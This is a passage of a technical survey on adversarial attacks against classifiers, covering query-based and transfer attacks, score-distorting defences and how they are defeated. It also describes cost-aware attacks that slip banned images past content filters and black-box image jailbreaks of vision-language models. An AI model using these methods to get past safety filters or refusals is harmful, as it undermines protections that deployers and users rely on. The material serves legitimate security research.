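| Medical devices' traffic | 12.6% | 97.8% | 95.2% | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| Water treatment plant | 32.8% | 91.2% | 89.0% | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| Water distribution network | 1.0% | 25.6% | 3.8% | 28.8% | 28.0% |

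PGD did badly because it doesn't take the rules into account, and it never produced a valid adversarial example for the loan data. CAPx clearly beat MoEvA2 on three of the datasets in the shorter runs. In the longer runs, MoEvA2 caught up on most datasets and beat CAPx on the loan data, but each of its iterations took from 6 to more than 100 times as long as one of CAPx's.

Nishad and colleagues had no list of rules for the two water systems, so they used normal sensor readings to learn a weighted sum that stays close to zero during normal operation. In the treatment plant, this sum averaged 0.0098 for normal readings and 0.17 for anomalous ones. An attack that keeps the sum low passes this check, but so would many physically impossible combinations of readings. The success rates for the water systems therefore don't show that an engineer would believe the altered readings.

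## What can an attacker do with only the model's answers?

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can still send it inputs, called queries, and use the answers to guide the search. An attack on an undefended image classifier often succeeds within a few hundred queries if the classifier returns a score for every class, but finding a small perturbation usually takes thousands if it returns only a label.

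### Estimating the gradient from scores

The simplest replacement for a backward pass is to measure the slope at each pixel value separately. The attacker raises one value slightly, queries the model, lowers the value by the same amount and queries again:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{f(x+h\,e_i)-f(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $f$ is the attacker's loss, $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ is a vector with 1 in entry $i$ and 0 elsewhere. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so estimating one gradient takes 301,056 queries, two for each value. Ten steps of projected gradient descent would take about three million.

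*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by updating a few pixel values at a time. It minimises Carlini and Wagner's weighted sum of perturbation size and loss, but replaces the hidden logits with the logarithms of the output probabilities. If the probabilities are precise, this loses nothing, because softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same total. The difference between two log-probabilities therefore equals the difference between the two logits.

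In each iteration, ZOO picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries and updates them. For large images, it first searches for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit, which leaves 3,072 values to optimise. If progress stalls, it switches to 64 by 64 pixels and concentrates on regions where the perturbation is already large. Chen and colleagues report that ZOO was about as effective as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. But they estimated slopes using a step of 0.0001, about a fortieth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. An attacker who has to upload such files would need a larger step, which would make the estimates rougher.

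Natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that Ilyas and colleagues applied to image classifiers in 2018, changes all the pixel values at once. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, write this kind of estimator as:

$$\hat g=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{f(x+\mu u_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a random direction, usually with normally distributed entries, and $\mu$ is a small step. The formula weights each direction by how fast the loss rises along it. Suppose the true gradient is (3, −4, 0), and take directions with entries of ±1 for simplicity. Along (1, −1, 1) the slope is 7, and along (1, 1, −1) it is −1. The average of 7 × (1, −1, 1) and −1 × (1, 1, −1) is (3, −4, 4), which is wrong only in the third entry. Including the directions (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1) in the average gives the exact gradient.

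Real images have far more dimensions than an attacker can test. With $m$ normally distributed directions in $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{m/(m+d)}$. For 100 directions and 150,528 pixel values, that is 0.026, so an L2 step along the estimate gains about 2.6% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. Searching over only 3,072 values, as ZOO does at first, raises the cosine to 0.18 within that smaller space. Bandits improves its estimates by assuming that the gradient changes little between steps and between neighbouring pixels. SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient's components.

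### Random search

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. At each step, it makes a random change to a square part of the image, queries the model once, and keeps the change if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

Under L-infinity, the attack sets the perturbation in each colour channel inside the square to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, because the best single step under that norm uses the whole budget at every pixel. Under L2, the pixels share one budget, so the attack erases the perturbation in one square and uses the freed length in another.

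In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) ran five score-based attacks on undefended networks with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The table shows the success rates and, for the successful attacks, the average number of queries. ZO-signSGD estimates the gradient from queries and uses only the sign of that estimate.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
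| --- | --- | --- |
| ZO-signSGD | 94.6%, 371 queries | 79.2%, 1,615 queries |
| NES | 99.5%, 347 queries | 99.3%, 1,406 queries |
| Bandits | 100%, 213 queries | 99.6%, 428 queries |
| SignHunter | 100%, 213 queries | 100%, 314 queries |
| Square Attack | 100%, 115 queries | 100%, 74 queries |

NES needed four times as many queries on the larger ImageNet pictures, while Square Attack needed fewer. But the perturbation budget of 0.05 is more than three times the 4/255 usually used for ImageNet, and these attacks would probably need more queries at that smaller budget.

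Javeri and colleagues found that, with at most 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on 99.4% of images under an L-infinity limit of 0.05, using 112 queries on average, and on 87.8% under an L2 limit of 1.0, using 466. A perturbation within the L-infinity limit can have an L2 length of up to 2.77, so the L2 attack was limited to a much smaller perturbation.

The largest comparison, *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), tested 29 query-based attacks. Square Attack did best among random searches and SignHunter among methods that only estimate gradients. MCG, which also uses a surrogate model to choose promising directions, did best overall among score-based attacks. Some images were hard for every attack, and the paper's plots suggest that they lie far from the boundary between classes. Two newer designs, ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, generally took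 more queries to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

### Attacks that see only the label

A decision-based attacker can't tell whether a small change has helped, because the label stays the same until the attack succeeds. The attacker therefore starts with an input that the model already labels differently from the original, such as a picture of something else or an image with heavy noise, and moves it towards the original.

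Boundary Attack, the first attack of this kind, takes small random steps that bring the image closer to the original on average, and keeps a step only if the label is still wrong. It originally needed more than 100,000 queries per image on large datasets such as ImageNet. HopSkipJump replaces the random steps with a search in three parts:

1. Use bisection on the line between the wrong-label image and the original to find a point just on the wrong side of the boundary. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the line.
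2. Estimate which way the boundary faces by querying many random points around that one.
3. Step further into the wrong-label region in the estimated direction, and repeat from the first part.

The estimate in the second part resembles the NES formula, but uses votes instead of slopes. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, write it as:

$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(x_t+\delta u_i)\,u_i$$

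Here $x_t$ is the boundary point, $\delta$ is a small distance, and $\phi$ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. Suppose the true direction is (0.6, −0.8), and the attacker tries (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The first and last give wrong labels, so the attacker adds them and subtracts the other two. Dividing the result by four gives (0.3, −0.6), which is about 10 degrees from the true direction.

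A flat boundary shows why the steps bring the image closer. Suppose the original is at (0, 0) and the model gives a wrong label wherever the second coordinate exceeds 1. The attacker starts at (3, 2) and bisects the line to the original, which locates the boundary at (1.5, 1), a distance of 1.80. A step of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary, into the wrongly labelled region, leads to (1.5, 2). Bisecting again from there gives (0.75, 1), at a distance of 1.25. Another step and bisection reduce the distance to 1.07, compared with a minimum possible distance of 1.

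This approach suits minimum-norm attacks because the attacker can compute the distance to the original without a query, and needs the model only to check that the label is still wrong. It suits L2 in particular because the votes estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and the nearest point on a flat boundary lies in that direction. Under L-infinity, the nearest point lies in the direction given by the signs of the perpendicular's components. For untargeted L-infinity attacks, Zheng and colleagues found that decision-based random searches generally needed fewer queries than methods that estimate a direction.

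The table below shows how the median L2 norm fell as the number of queries rose in tests by Salmani and colleagues on 500 ImageNet pictures. SurFree, GeoDA and CGBA are later decision-based attacks. The query counts are approximate because the group fixed a weighted total in which some queries counted more than others. The conversion to query counts assumes that half the queries had the higher weight.

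| Queries per image | SurFree | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | CGBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 17.49 | 23.72 | 10.80 | 9.97 |
| 3,000 | 5.21 | 4.66 | 4.02 | 2.22 |
| 5,000 | 5.19 | 2.77 | 3.21 | 1.42 |
| 6,700 | 4.09 | 2.24 | 2.80 | 1.21 |

A median below 3.0 means that the attack succeeded on more than half the images at the usual ImageNet budget. After 500 queries, none of the attacks had a median close to 3.0. CGBA's median fell below 3.0 within about 3,000 queries and HopSkipJump's within 5,000, while SurFree's was still above 4 after 6,700.

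### When some queries cost more than others

Queries often carry different risks for the attacker, which a simple count doesn't measure. An attacker trying to get a banned image past a content filter risks a penalty whenever the filter flags a test image. Salmani and colleagues give the example of the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day but may suspend an account after 5 to 10 violations. The filter would flag about half the queries in an ordinary decision-based attack, so the account would last about 20 posts.

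Earlier "stealthy" attacks avoided flagged queries almost entirely, but at the price of many more harmless ones. One version of HopSkipJump made about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, while the daily posting limit would require about 400. The 2025 framework therefore minimises the total cost:

$$\text{cost}=c^*\,N_{\text{flagged}}+N_{\text{unflagged}}$$

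where $c^*$ is the cost of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one. The framework changes both main parts of the attack.

It tests a point $1/(c^*+1)$ of the way from the wrong-label end of the search interval, rather than the midpoint. If $c^*=3$, that is a quarter of the way along. Most tests then have the lower cost but rule out only a quarter of the interval, while the occasional higher-cost test rules out three-quarters. With 16 possible positions, the average cost of finding the boundary falls only from 8 to about 7.4. The advantage grows with the cost ratio, and at $c^*=1{,}000$ ordinary bisection cost about 2.5 times as much.

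To estimate the boundary's direction, the framework moves the centre of the random queries further into the unflagged region and gives more weight to the remaining flagged answers. If 90% of the queries are unflagged, each flagged answer counts nine times as much as an unflagged one.

With $c^*=1{,}000$ and a total cost of 250,000, the two changes reduced HopSkipJump's median L2 norm from 23.72 to 12.28. At $c^*=2$, they reduced it only from 2.24 to 2.13, and GeoDA got slightly worse. The best median at $c^*=1{,}000$ was 4.35, for a modified GeoDA on a second network, which was still 45% above the usual budget of 3.0. Penalties for suspicious queries can therefore limit an attacker even if the model's answers are accurate.

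### Defences that distort the scores

Several defences leave the predicted label alone but return misleading scores. Random logit scaling, a method from Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies all the logits by a new random number for each query. If the logits are (5, 3, 1), the gap between the two highest probabilities is 0.75. Multiplying the logits by 0.5 reduces the gap to 0.42, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to almost 1. An attacker who sees the gap shrink can't tell whether the latest change to the image caused it.

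On ImageNet, scaling the scores by a number between 0.5 and 1,000 reduced the success rate of NES from 99.3% to 56.9% and that of Square Attack from 100% to 48.5%. But Square Attack's successes took an average of only 14 queries, so many images must have been misclassified before the scores could guide the search much. Distorting the scores can't protect an image that the model would misclassify after almost any large perturbation.

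Attackers can reduce random distortion of the scores by sending each image several times and averaging the answers. On CIFAR-10, averaging 10 answers raised Square Attack's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% against a defence that multiplies the logits by a random factor between 0.5 and 10. Attackers can also cancel this factor without extra queries by using the difference of logits ratio, which Croce and Hein designed for white-box attacks. The ratio stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by the same number. Attackers can compute it from log-probabilities if the model returns precise scores for at least three classes.

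Another defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), changes the model's scores by a fixed rule. Its linear version divides the possible values of the margin, which is the correct class's lead, into intervals and reverses the slope in each. With intervals of length 6, an attacker who lowers the true margin from 4 to 3 sees it rise from 2 to 3. The attacker can overcome this by accepting changes that appear to raise the margin. A later version of AAA uses a wave with rising and falling parts, but two groups found that switching direction after several failures is effective against it. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, this raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, while the average number of queries rose from 115 to 2,946.

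Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tried to block both directions at once. They divide each interval into narrow slices that alternate between two formulas. If the interval starts at $b$ and has length $\tau$, a true margin $M$ appears as one of:

$$b+h\tau+(1-h)(M-b)\qquad\text{or}\qquad b+h\tau-h(M-b)$$

With $b=0$, $\tau=6$ and $h=0.3$, a margin of 4 appears as either 4.6 or 0.6, and a margin of 3 as either 3.9 or 0.9. An attacker who reaches a displayed value of 0.6 is stuck, because reducing the true margin further within the interval raises the displayed value.

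The table shows how many ImageNet pictures a WideResNet-50 still classified correctly after 2,500 queries of Square Attack, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The undefended network classified all the pictures correctly at the start. Simulated annealing often accepts apparently worse changes at first, and does so less often later.

| Defence | Ordinary attack | Reverses when stuck | Simulated annealing |
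| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 58.1% |
| Random noise on the input | 53.3% | 55.7% | 56.2% |
| AAA, linear | 73.4% | 22.2% | 61.9% |
| AAA, wave | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 71.9% | 60.9% |

Simulated annealing was a weak attack, since it left even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy. It therefore gives limited support to Fu and colleagues' conclusion that their defence is the strongest in the worst case, where accuracy fell to 60.9%. A stronger attack uses the defence's formulas. Within each interval, the second formula gives only values up to $b+h\tau$ and the first only values above it, so an attacker can tell from the displayed value which formula the defence used. In the example, 0.6 is below 1.8, so the true margin must be (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 4. An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can recover every margin this way, and none of the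 tactics in the table does so.

In October 2026, Javeri and colleagues published a defence that distorts the network's scores differently for each image. It uses the network's gradients to find scores whose apparent slope points away from the true one. An attacker can't remove the distortion by averaging repeated queries, because it is the same every time. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 87.8% to 4.2% under L2 and from 99.4% to 30.7% under L-infinity.

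Against the defence on an ImageNet vision transformer, two adaptive attacks had success rates of 24.0% and 30.1%, but ordinary Square Attack reached 33.8%. The adaptive attacks were therefore not the worst case. The averaging attack may have wasted most of its queries, because it repeated each one ten times.

### What the defences cost ordinary users

A defence that distorts the scores doesn't affect users who need only the label, but it can make the scores less useful as a measure of confidence. With random logit scaling, the same image can get a different confidence each time. On CIFAR-10, the scaling raised the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%. That could matter in medicine, where a doctor may want to review only the uncertain cases. AAA's wave version lowered the error to 2.2% because it also corrects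 the scores' calibration.

Dashed Line Defense can shift the margin by up to 6. If the scores are logits, this changes the odds between the top two classes by a factor of up to about 400. The defence by Javeri and colleagues changed the probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, out of a possible 2. This exceeds the stated limit of 0.5, perhaps because the method rescales the probabilities after optimising them. The defence also adds about 15% to the time the model takes to answer. Adding random noise to the input has a different drawback, since it can change the label. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points.

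None of the defences that preserve the label stops a decision-based attack, because such an attack doesn't use the scores. At best, they force an attacker to make the thousands of queries that the attack needs.

### Random swaps in text

For text, random search works much like Square Attack does for images. The attacker replaces a random token, queries the model, and keeps the swap if the target becomes more likely. Without a gradient to suggest promising tokens, most of the swaps the attacker tries don't help. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, for example, did far worse when Ciosek and colleagues replaced its gradient-based shortlists with random tokens.

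An attacker who can see output probabilities needs far fewer queries to tell whether a change to the prompt helps. Suppose a prompt gives the answer "bananas are blue" a probability of 1%, and a swap raises it to 1.2%. An attacker who can see the probability of each target token learns this from one query per prompt. An attacker who sees only sampled answers has to count how often the phrase appears, and would need about 22,000 answers to each prompt for the difference to be twice its standard error. If the model always gives its most likely answer, the attacker sees no change until the swap succeeds.

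Some services show probabilities only for the few most likely tokens. An unlikely target token may then be missing from the list, so the attacker can't measure small improvements until the token becomes likely enough to appear.

### Images for vision-language models

When a language model accepts images, the attacker has a continuous input to work with, so gradient estimates can work there too. Guan, Jin and Wang tested this on three open models in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (January 2026), searching for images that make a model comply with requests it should refuse.

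Each step estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at two images, one with a random pattern added and one with the same pattern subtracted. The attack then takes the sign of this estimate. With only one random pattern, the result is either the pattern's signs or their opposites, so each step uses very little information. The attack compensates by using up to 50,000 forward passes.

With no limit on the perturbation, human judges found the attack succeeded on 83% of test requests for InstructBLIP, 73% for LLaVA and 60% for MiniGPT-4. Optimising the image on one graphics card took 10.3 hours for InstructBLIP, 19.4 for LLaVA and 29.5 for MiniGPT-4.

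Guan and colleagues also compared their attack with an earlier white-box attack on MiniGPT-4, using 40 requests in four categories and another language model as the judge. The table shows success rates averaged over the categories. When the image was unaltered, MiniGPT-4 complied 36.3% of the time.

| L-infinity budget | White-box attack | Gradient-free attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16/255 | 62.6% | 60.0% |
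| 32/255 | 76.3% | 65.7% |
| 64/255 | 74.2% | 80.5% |
| No limit | 79.2% | 77.5% |

With so few requests, the small differences may be due to chance, and so may the white-box attack's slight decline between 32/255 and 64/255. The attack also needs more access than a chat window gives, because its loss is the negative log-probability of a set of chosen answers and the attacker must be able to look up how likely the model is to give each one.

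## When does an image built on one model fool another?

An adversarial image built on a surrogate can fool the victim when the two models respond similarly to the same pixel changes and the attack hasn't fitted the image too closely to the surrogate. In a benchmark from February 2026, a plain iterative attack fooled models and defences other than its surrogate about 22% of the time, while the best method averaged 90%. Making the victim give a chosen wrong answer is much harder than causing just any error.

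### Why adversarial images transfer

Suppose an attacker takes one L2 step of length $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, $g_s$. If the victim's loss is nearly linear around the image and has gradient $g_v$, the step raises that loss by

$$g_v\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\,\|g_v\|_2\cos\theta,\qquad \delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{g_s}{\|g_s\|_2}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. For $g_s=(3,-4,0)$, $g_v=(2,-1,2)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the step is (0.06, −0.08, 0) and raises the victim's loss by 0.20. With white-box access to the victim, the attacker could have gained 0.30. The cosine of the angle is 2/3, which accounts for the difference.

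A surrogate's gradient can help an attacker even if it is only loosely aligned with the victim's. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.003 with the victim's gradient. If the surrogate's gradient had a cosine similarity of only 0.1, a step along it would, to first order, raise the victim's loss almost 40 times as much as a random step of the same length.

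*Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (Idika and Akturk, 2021) lists three factors that affect transfer, which Demontis and colleagues identified in 2019. Two appear in the formula, namely the size of the victim's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's. The third is how much the surrogate's loss varies from place to place, because an attack on a bumpy loss can end on a peak that the victim's loss lacks. Gradients can align because models that learn the same task from similar data rely on similar features. Goodfellow's group made a related argument in 2014, that a perturbation is more likely to transfer if it aligns closely with a model's weights.

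The victim's sensitivity can matter more than its resemblance to the surrogate. Wang and colleagues tested TGR, an attack that builds its images on a vision transformer. The images fooled two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, 80.3% and 76.1% of the time, but fooled three other transformer designs only 61.3% to 75.1% of the time. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, also found that images transferred better to a VGG-16 network where its gradient was larger.

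There is also evidence for shared features. Some attacks disturb a network's intermediate layers instead of its final output. One, BFA, is designed to suppress features specific to the surrogate and strengthen those that other models are likely to share. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it fooled the other models and defences 69% of the time on average. An earlier attack, ILA, which simply pushes the features at one layer further from their original values, averaged 35%.

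### How close fitting to the surrogate harms transfer

An iterative attack searches for the changes to an image that most raise the surrogate's loss, including changes that exploit quirks of that one network. Poor transfer is therefore usually attributed to overfitting to the surrogate. The one-step sign method fits the surrogate less closely. In the benchmark, it fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, only 49.2% of the time, but it fooled the other models 29% of the time, compared with 22% for the iterative version.

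More attack steps can make transfer worse. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) attacked Inception-v3 with images built on ResNet-50. The iterative sign method's success rate peaked at 37.1% after two steps and fell to 15.5% after 20.

They blame the step size. For pixel value $i$, a sign step of size $\alpha$ equals an ordinary gradient step multiplied by $\alpha/|g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the gradient entry for that value. As the attack nears a maximum, the gradient shrinks and this multiplier grows, so the attack overshoots. If a gradient entry falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the multiplier rises tenfold. Their remedy replaces the sign step with a gradient step whose multiplier for each pixel value may fall but never rise, and they report that this improves transfer.

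Tao and colleagues also prove that, if the loss is concave, the method approaches the maximum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ in $T$ steps. But the proof is about the surrogate's loss, and if overfitting is the problem, getting closer to the surrogate's maximum won't necessarily help against the victim.

A more accurate surrogate isn't necessarily a better one. In tests on commercial image services, Mao and colleagues found that pretraining a surrogate on a large dataset raised its accuracy by about 5%, but images built on it caused errors 1.8 percentage points less often. Depth had no consistent effect either. VGG-16 worked better than the shallower VGG-11 and VGG-13 and the deeper VGG-19.

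The attacker can also change the surrogate during the attack. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) adjust the perturbation to raise the surrogate's loss while adjusting the surrogate's weights to lower it, so the perturbation has to keep working as the surrogate changes. The method also learns a starting perturbation and restores the original weights before each new round.

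The group reports a 26.2% gain in success on ImageNet across ten victims and 16 base attacks. However, the attack used a second network, Inception-v3, to choose the starting perturbation, and three of the ten victims were robust networks from the Inception family. Part of the gain may therefore come from using a second surrogate related to those three victims.

### Momentum, transformed inputs, flat regions and ensembles

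Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. Wang and colleagues give the update as

$$m_{t+1}=\mu\,m_t+\frac{\nabla L(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla L(x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=P_\varepsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})\big)$$

where $\mu$ controls how much of the past the attack keeps. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 4, −1 and 3 in successive steps. The plain sign method brightens the pixel, darkens it and brightens it again, for a net change of one step. With $\mu=1$, the running totals are 4, 3 and 6, so the pixel gets brighter each time. A brief reversal, which may be a quirk of the surrogate, no longer changes the direction.

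Input transformation instead averages the gradient over several altered copies of the image:

$$\bar g=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\nabla_x L\big(T_i(x),y\big)$$

Each $T_i$ is a change that shouldn't affect what the picture shows. The earliest such attack, DIM, resizes the image at random and pads it to a fixed size. Others shift the image, scale its pixel values or mix in a little of another picture. BSR cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. A perturbation that works on all the transformed copies is less likely to depend on the exact position where the surrogate detects a feature.

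Another approach looks for a flat region, where the loss stays high if the image changes slightly. One attack, called reverse adversarial perturbation, writes this as

$$\max_{\delta}\ \min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_n}L(x+\delta+n,\,y)$$

The inner search finds the small change $n$ that lowers the loss most, and the outer search finds a perturbation whose loss stays high despite that change. To see why this helps, suppose the victim's loss has the same shape as the surrogate's but is shifted slightly. If the attack ends on a sharp peak, where the surrogate's loss drops from 6 to 1 over that distance, the victim's loss is only 1. If it ends on a flatter peak, where the surrogate's loss drops from 4 to 3.5, the victim's loss is 3.5.

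Most attacks of this kind avoid the inner search by averaging gradients at random points nearby. Variance tuning adds a correction to the current gradient, equal to the average gradient nearby minus the current one. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the current gradient cancels, leaving only the average. A stronger method, GRA, also uses nearby gradients and takes smaller steps when the direction of change keeps reversing.

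An ensemble attack uses several surrogates, for instance by maximising a weighted sum of their losses:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_k w_k L_k(x+\delta,y)$$

Averaging the surrogates' gradients can cancel quirks that the surrogates don't share. Suppose a victim has the gradient (2, −1) and two surrogates have the gradients (2, 3) and (2, −2). With an L2 budget of 0.1, a step along the first surrogate's gradient raises the victim's loss by 0.028. A step along the average of the two surrogates' gradients, (2, 0.5), raises it by 0.170. The largest possible increase is 0.224.

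Using several surrogate models instead of one helped considerably in the benchmark. The momentum attack fooled four vision transformers 23% of the time on average when it used ResNet-50 alone, and 54% when it used four convolutional networks. Wang and colleagues recommend adjusting the surrogates' weights during the attack, but their results give little support for this. Three of the four adaptive methods they cite did worse than simple averaging, and the fourth was 0.3 percentage points better.

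### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues compared more than 100 attacks under common settings. In the main tests, they built adversarial images from 1,000 photographs, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, an L-infinity limit of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. They tested these images on three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. One defence is an adversarially trained network, another averages its predictions over random noise, and the other three are designed to clean the image before classifying it.

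The table shows success rates for some of the attacks. The published averages include the surrogate, which raises the iterative method's average from 21.7% to 27.7%, so the averages in the last column exclude it.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Vision transformer (ViT) | Average of the other twelve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step sign method | 49.2% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| Iterative sign method | 99.6% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
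| Momentum | 99.9% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| DIM (resizing and padding) | 98.7% | 27.5% | 45.6% |
| Variance tuning with momentum | 99.6% | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| GRA (nearby gradients) | 97.5% | 46.3% | 65.4% |
| BSR (shuffled blocks) | 99.0% | 54.3% | 71.9% |
| MEF (flat regions) | 99.3% | 68.4% | 75.7% |
| DRA (fine-tuned surrogate) | 94.3% | 75.3% | 85.8% |
| OPS (many transformations and random changes) | 99.8% | 90.6% | 90.4% |

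An attack's success on the surrogate model barely predicts how well it transfers. Nine of the ten attacks fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, at least 94% of the time, but their average success rates on the other models ranged from 22% to 90%.

The rates overstate the effect of attacks on some defences, because the benchmark also counts images that a model would misclassify without an attack. The adversarially trained network was wrong on 39.7% of images under the iterative method and 40.6% under momentum, but it would probably have misclassified most of these anyway. OPS raised the figure to 60.9%, so strong transfer attacks do affect this network, though much less than that figure suggests.

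The benchmark gives every attack the same number of steps, but some attacks need more computation per step. Averaging the gradient over 20 copies of an image takes 20 backward passes per step, whereas the plain iterative method takes one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and recommend that researchers report it. They also advise saving adversarial images as ordinary image files before testing them, because several studies had tested unrounded pixel values that such files cannot store.

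Some newer attacks did worse than older ones. Variance tuning, for example, beat several later gradient-based methods. Wang and colleagues attribute this to researchers comparing their new attacks only with weak alternatives. They also warn against ranking attacks across categories, since an attacker can combine momentum, transformations and an ensemble.

### Four commercial image services

Mao and colleagues tested transfer against Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They applied 180 combinations of surrogate and attack to 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, which gave 36,000 altered images. The L-infinity budget was 0.1, or about 25/255, and they acknowledge that some of the noise was visible.

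Judging success was difficult because the services return several labels, each with a confidence score, and use different names for the same thing. A service might label a baseball as "sports". The group drew up lists of acceptable labels for each class and ignored labels below a confidence threshold, which was 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for the other two. They counted an attack as successful if no acceptable label remained. This definition also counts as successes any photographs that a service would have mislabelled without an attack.

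The average error rate across attacks that used ResNet surrogates was 23.2% for Google, 19.3% for Baidu, 7.1% for Amazon and 6.4% for Aliyun. These figures can't be used to rank the services' security, because the label lists and thresholds differed.

The one-step sign method again transferred better than its iterative version, by 7 percentage points with ResNet surrogates and 15 with VGG surrogates. Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack was among the worst at transferring. Photographs that the surrogate misclassified without an attack made better starting points, probably because they also lie close to the boundary between classes on other models.

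### Does the L2 size of a perturbation decide transfer?

Across these attacks, the average L2 norm of the perturbation had a correlation above 0.8 with the services' error rates, compared with at most 0.41 for the L-infinity norm. After Mao and colleagues removed the part of the L-infinity norm predictable from the L2 norm, the remaining correlation was slightly negative. They conclude that transfer depends on L2 size, not L-infinity size.

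To test this, they changed every pixel value by +0.1 or −0.1 at random. This gives the largest L2 norm the L-infinity budget allows, about 89 for their 512 by 512 pixel images. The noise caused errors on 39.1% of images at Google, 36.7% at Baidu, 25.4% at Aliyun and 16.5% at Amazon, more than many of the gradient attacks did.

But heavy noise makes any photograph harder to recognise, so a service may fail on a noisy picture because the noise has degraded it, not because the service shares a weakness with the surrogate. The group also redrew the noise up to 1,000 times until it fooled the surrogate, so the noise was not purely random. Testing noise of the same size without this selection would show how much of the effect came from lower image quality alone.

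The correlations have weaknesses as well. Most of the attacks used the full L-infinity budget of 0.1, so that norm hardly varied and couldn't have explained much. The attacks with small L2 norms were mainly those that stop as soon as they fool the surrogate. Their images may transfer badly because they barely fool the surrogate, not only because the perturbations are small.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, separated the two norms more carefully. They ran seven gradient optimisers on four surrogate models, all with an L-infinity budget of 16 levels out of 255, and measured the average error rate of nine victim models. They compared L2 sizes by the root-mean-square change, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values.

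At the same loss on the surrogate, attacks generally transferred better when the optimiser produced a perturbation with a larger L2 norm. Rewarding a larger L2 norm during the attack improved transfer for every optimiser and surrogate. When every attack stopped at a root-mean-square change of 15 levels, attacks from almost all the optimisers transferred equally well.

These results suggest another reason why one step can transfer better than many. Projected gradient descent typically produced a root-mean-square change of about 7 levels, compared with 12 for momentum attacks and the maximum of 16 for the one-step method. A value that goes up in some steps and down in others ends up close to where it started. If an attack takes $T$ steps of size $\varepsilon/T$ and the signs are random, the root-mean-square change is

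$$\sqrt{T\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{T}\right)^2}=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt T}$$

If gradients were random, a budget of 16 levels would give a typical perturbation of 11.3 levels after two steps and 3.6 after 20. Real gradients aren't random, but smaller perturbations may partly explain the drop in transfer that Tao and colleagues measured over the same range of steps.

L2 size can't be the whole explanation, however. The one-step method's perturbation already has about the largest L2 norm that the L-infinity budget allows, yet the method averaged 29% on the other twelve models and defences in the 2026 benchmark, while MEF averaged 76% and OPS 90%. MEF and OPS must therefore be choosing better directions. The equal results that Chen and colleagues found at 15 levels apply only to their seven optimisers, none of which used transformed images or an ensemble.

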